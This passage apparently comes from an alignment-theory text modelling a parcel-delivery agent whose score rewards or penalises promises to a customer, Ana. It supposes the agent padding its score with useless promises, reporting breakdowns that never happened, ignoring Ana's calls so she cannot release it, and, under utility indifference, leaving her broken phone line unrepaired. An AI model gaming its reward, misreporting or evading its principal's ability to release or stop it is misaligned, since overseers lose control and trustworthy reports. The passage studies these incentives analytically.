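With the bonus, the agent should promise as much as it can. Suppose it can promise to text Ana the time at noon, which is of no use to her and lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. With the bonus, each promise it keeps adds a net 4.9, so four of them add more than delivering the parcel with its bonus. This is the same problem as Abbey's shoelaces. Engineers could make the bonus proportional to what the promised act is worth to the promisee, so that the useless texts would earn no bonus. But the agent would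 still gain by promising every useful thing it was going to do anyway.

With the penalty, a promise never raises the agent's score by itself, and it can lower it because the agent may have to turn down a better job or may fail to deliver through no fault of its own. Suppose that early in the morning there is a 30% chance the rival job will come up, and a separate 10% chance the van will break down before the agent can do either job. Without a promise, the agent's expected score is 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12) = 9.54. With one, it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. So the agent should promise only if doing so brings some other benefit worth more than 1.04.

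Some reluctance is reasonable, since people shouldn't promise things they may be unable to do. But if the function leaves out what the promise is worth to Ana, the agent will promise too rarely. If being able to plan her day is worth 2 to her and the engineers include this in the score, the agent will make the promise. They could also waive the penalty for breakdowns, which would lower the expected loss from promising to 0.54, but the agent would then have a reason to report breakdowns that never happened.

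If Ana releases the agent, it gains 2 with the penalty but loses 3 with the bonus, because with the bonus it could have scored 15 and the rival job gives it only 12. An agent with the bonus would therefore have a reason not to answer her calls.

Researchers have tried to solve a similar problem with off switches by a method called indifference, which adjusts the score so that the agent does equally well whether or not anyone presses the switch. Engineers could adapt it to the penalty version by subtracting 2 whenever Ana releases the agent, whatever it does afterwards. The rival job would then score 10 after a release, the same as delivering without one, so the agent would have no reason to seek or avoid a release. But it would also have no reason to repair the phone line that Ana needs to release it, just as an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken off switch.
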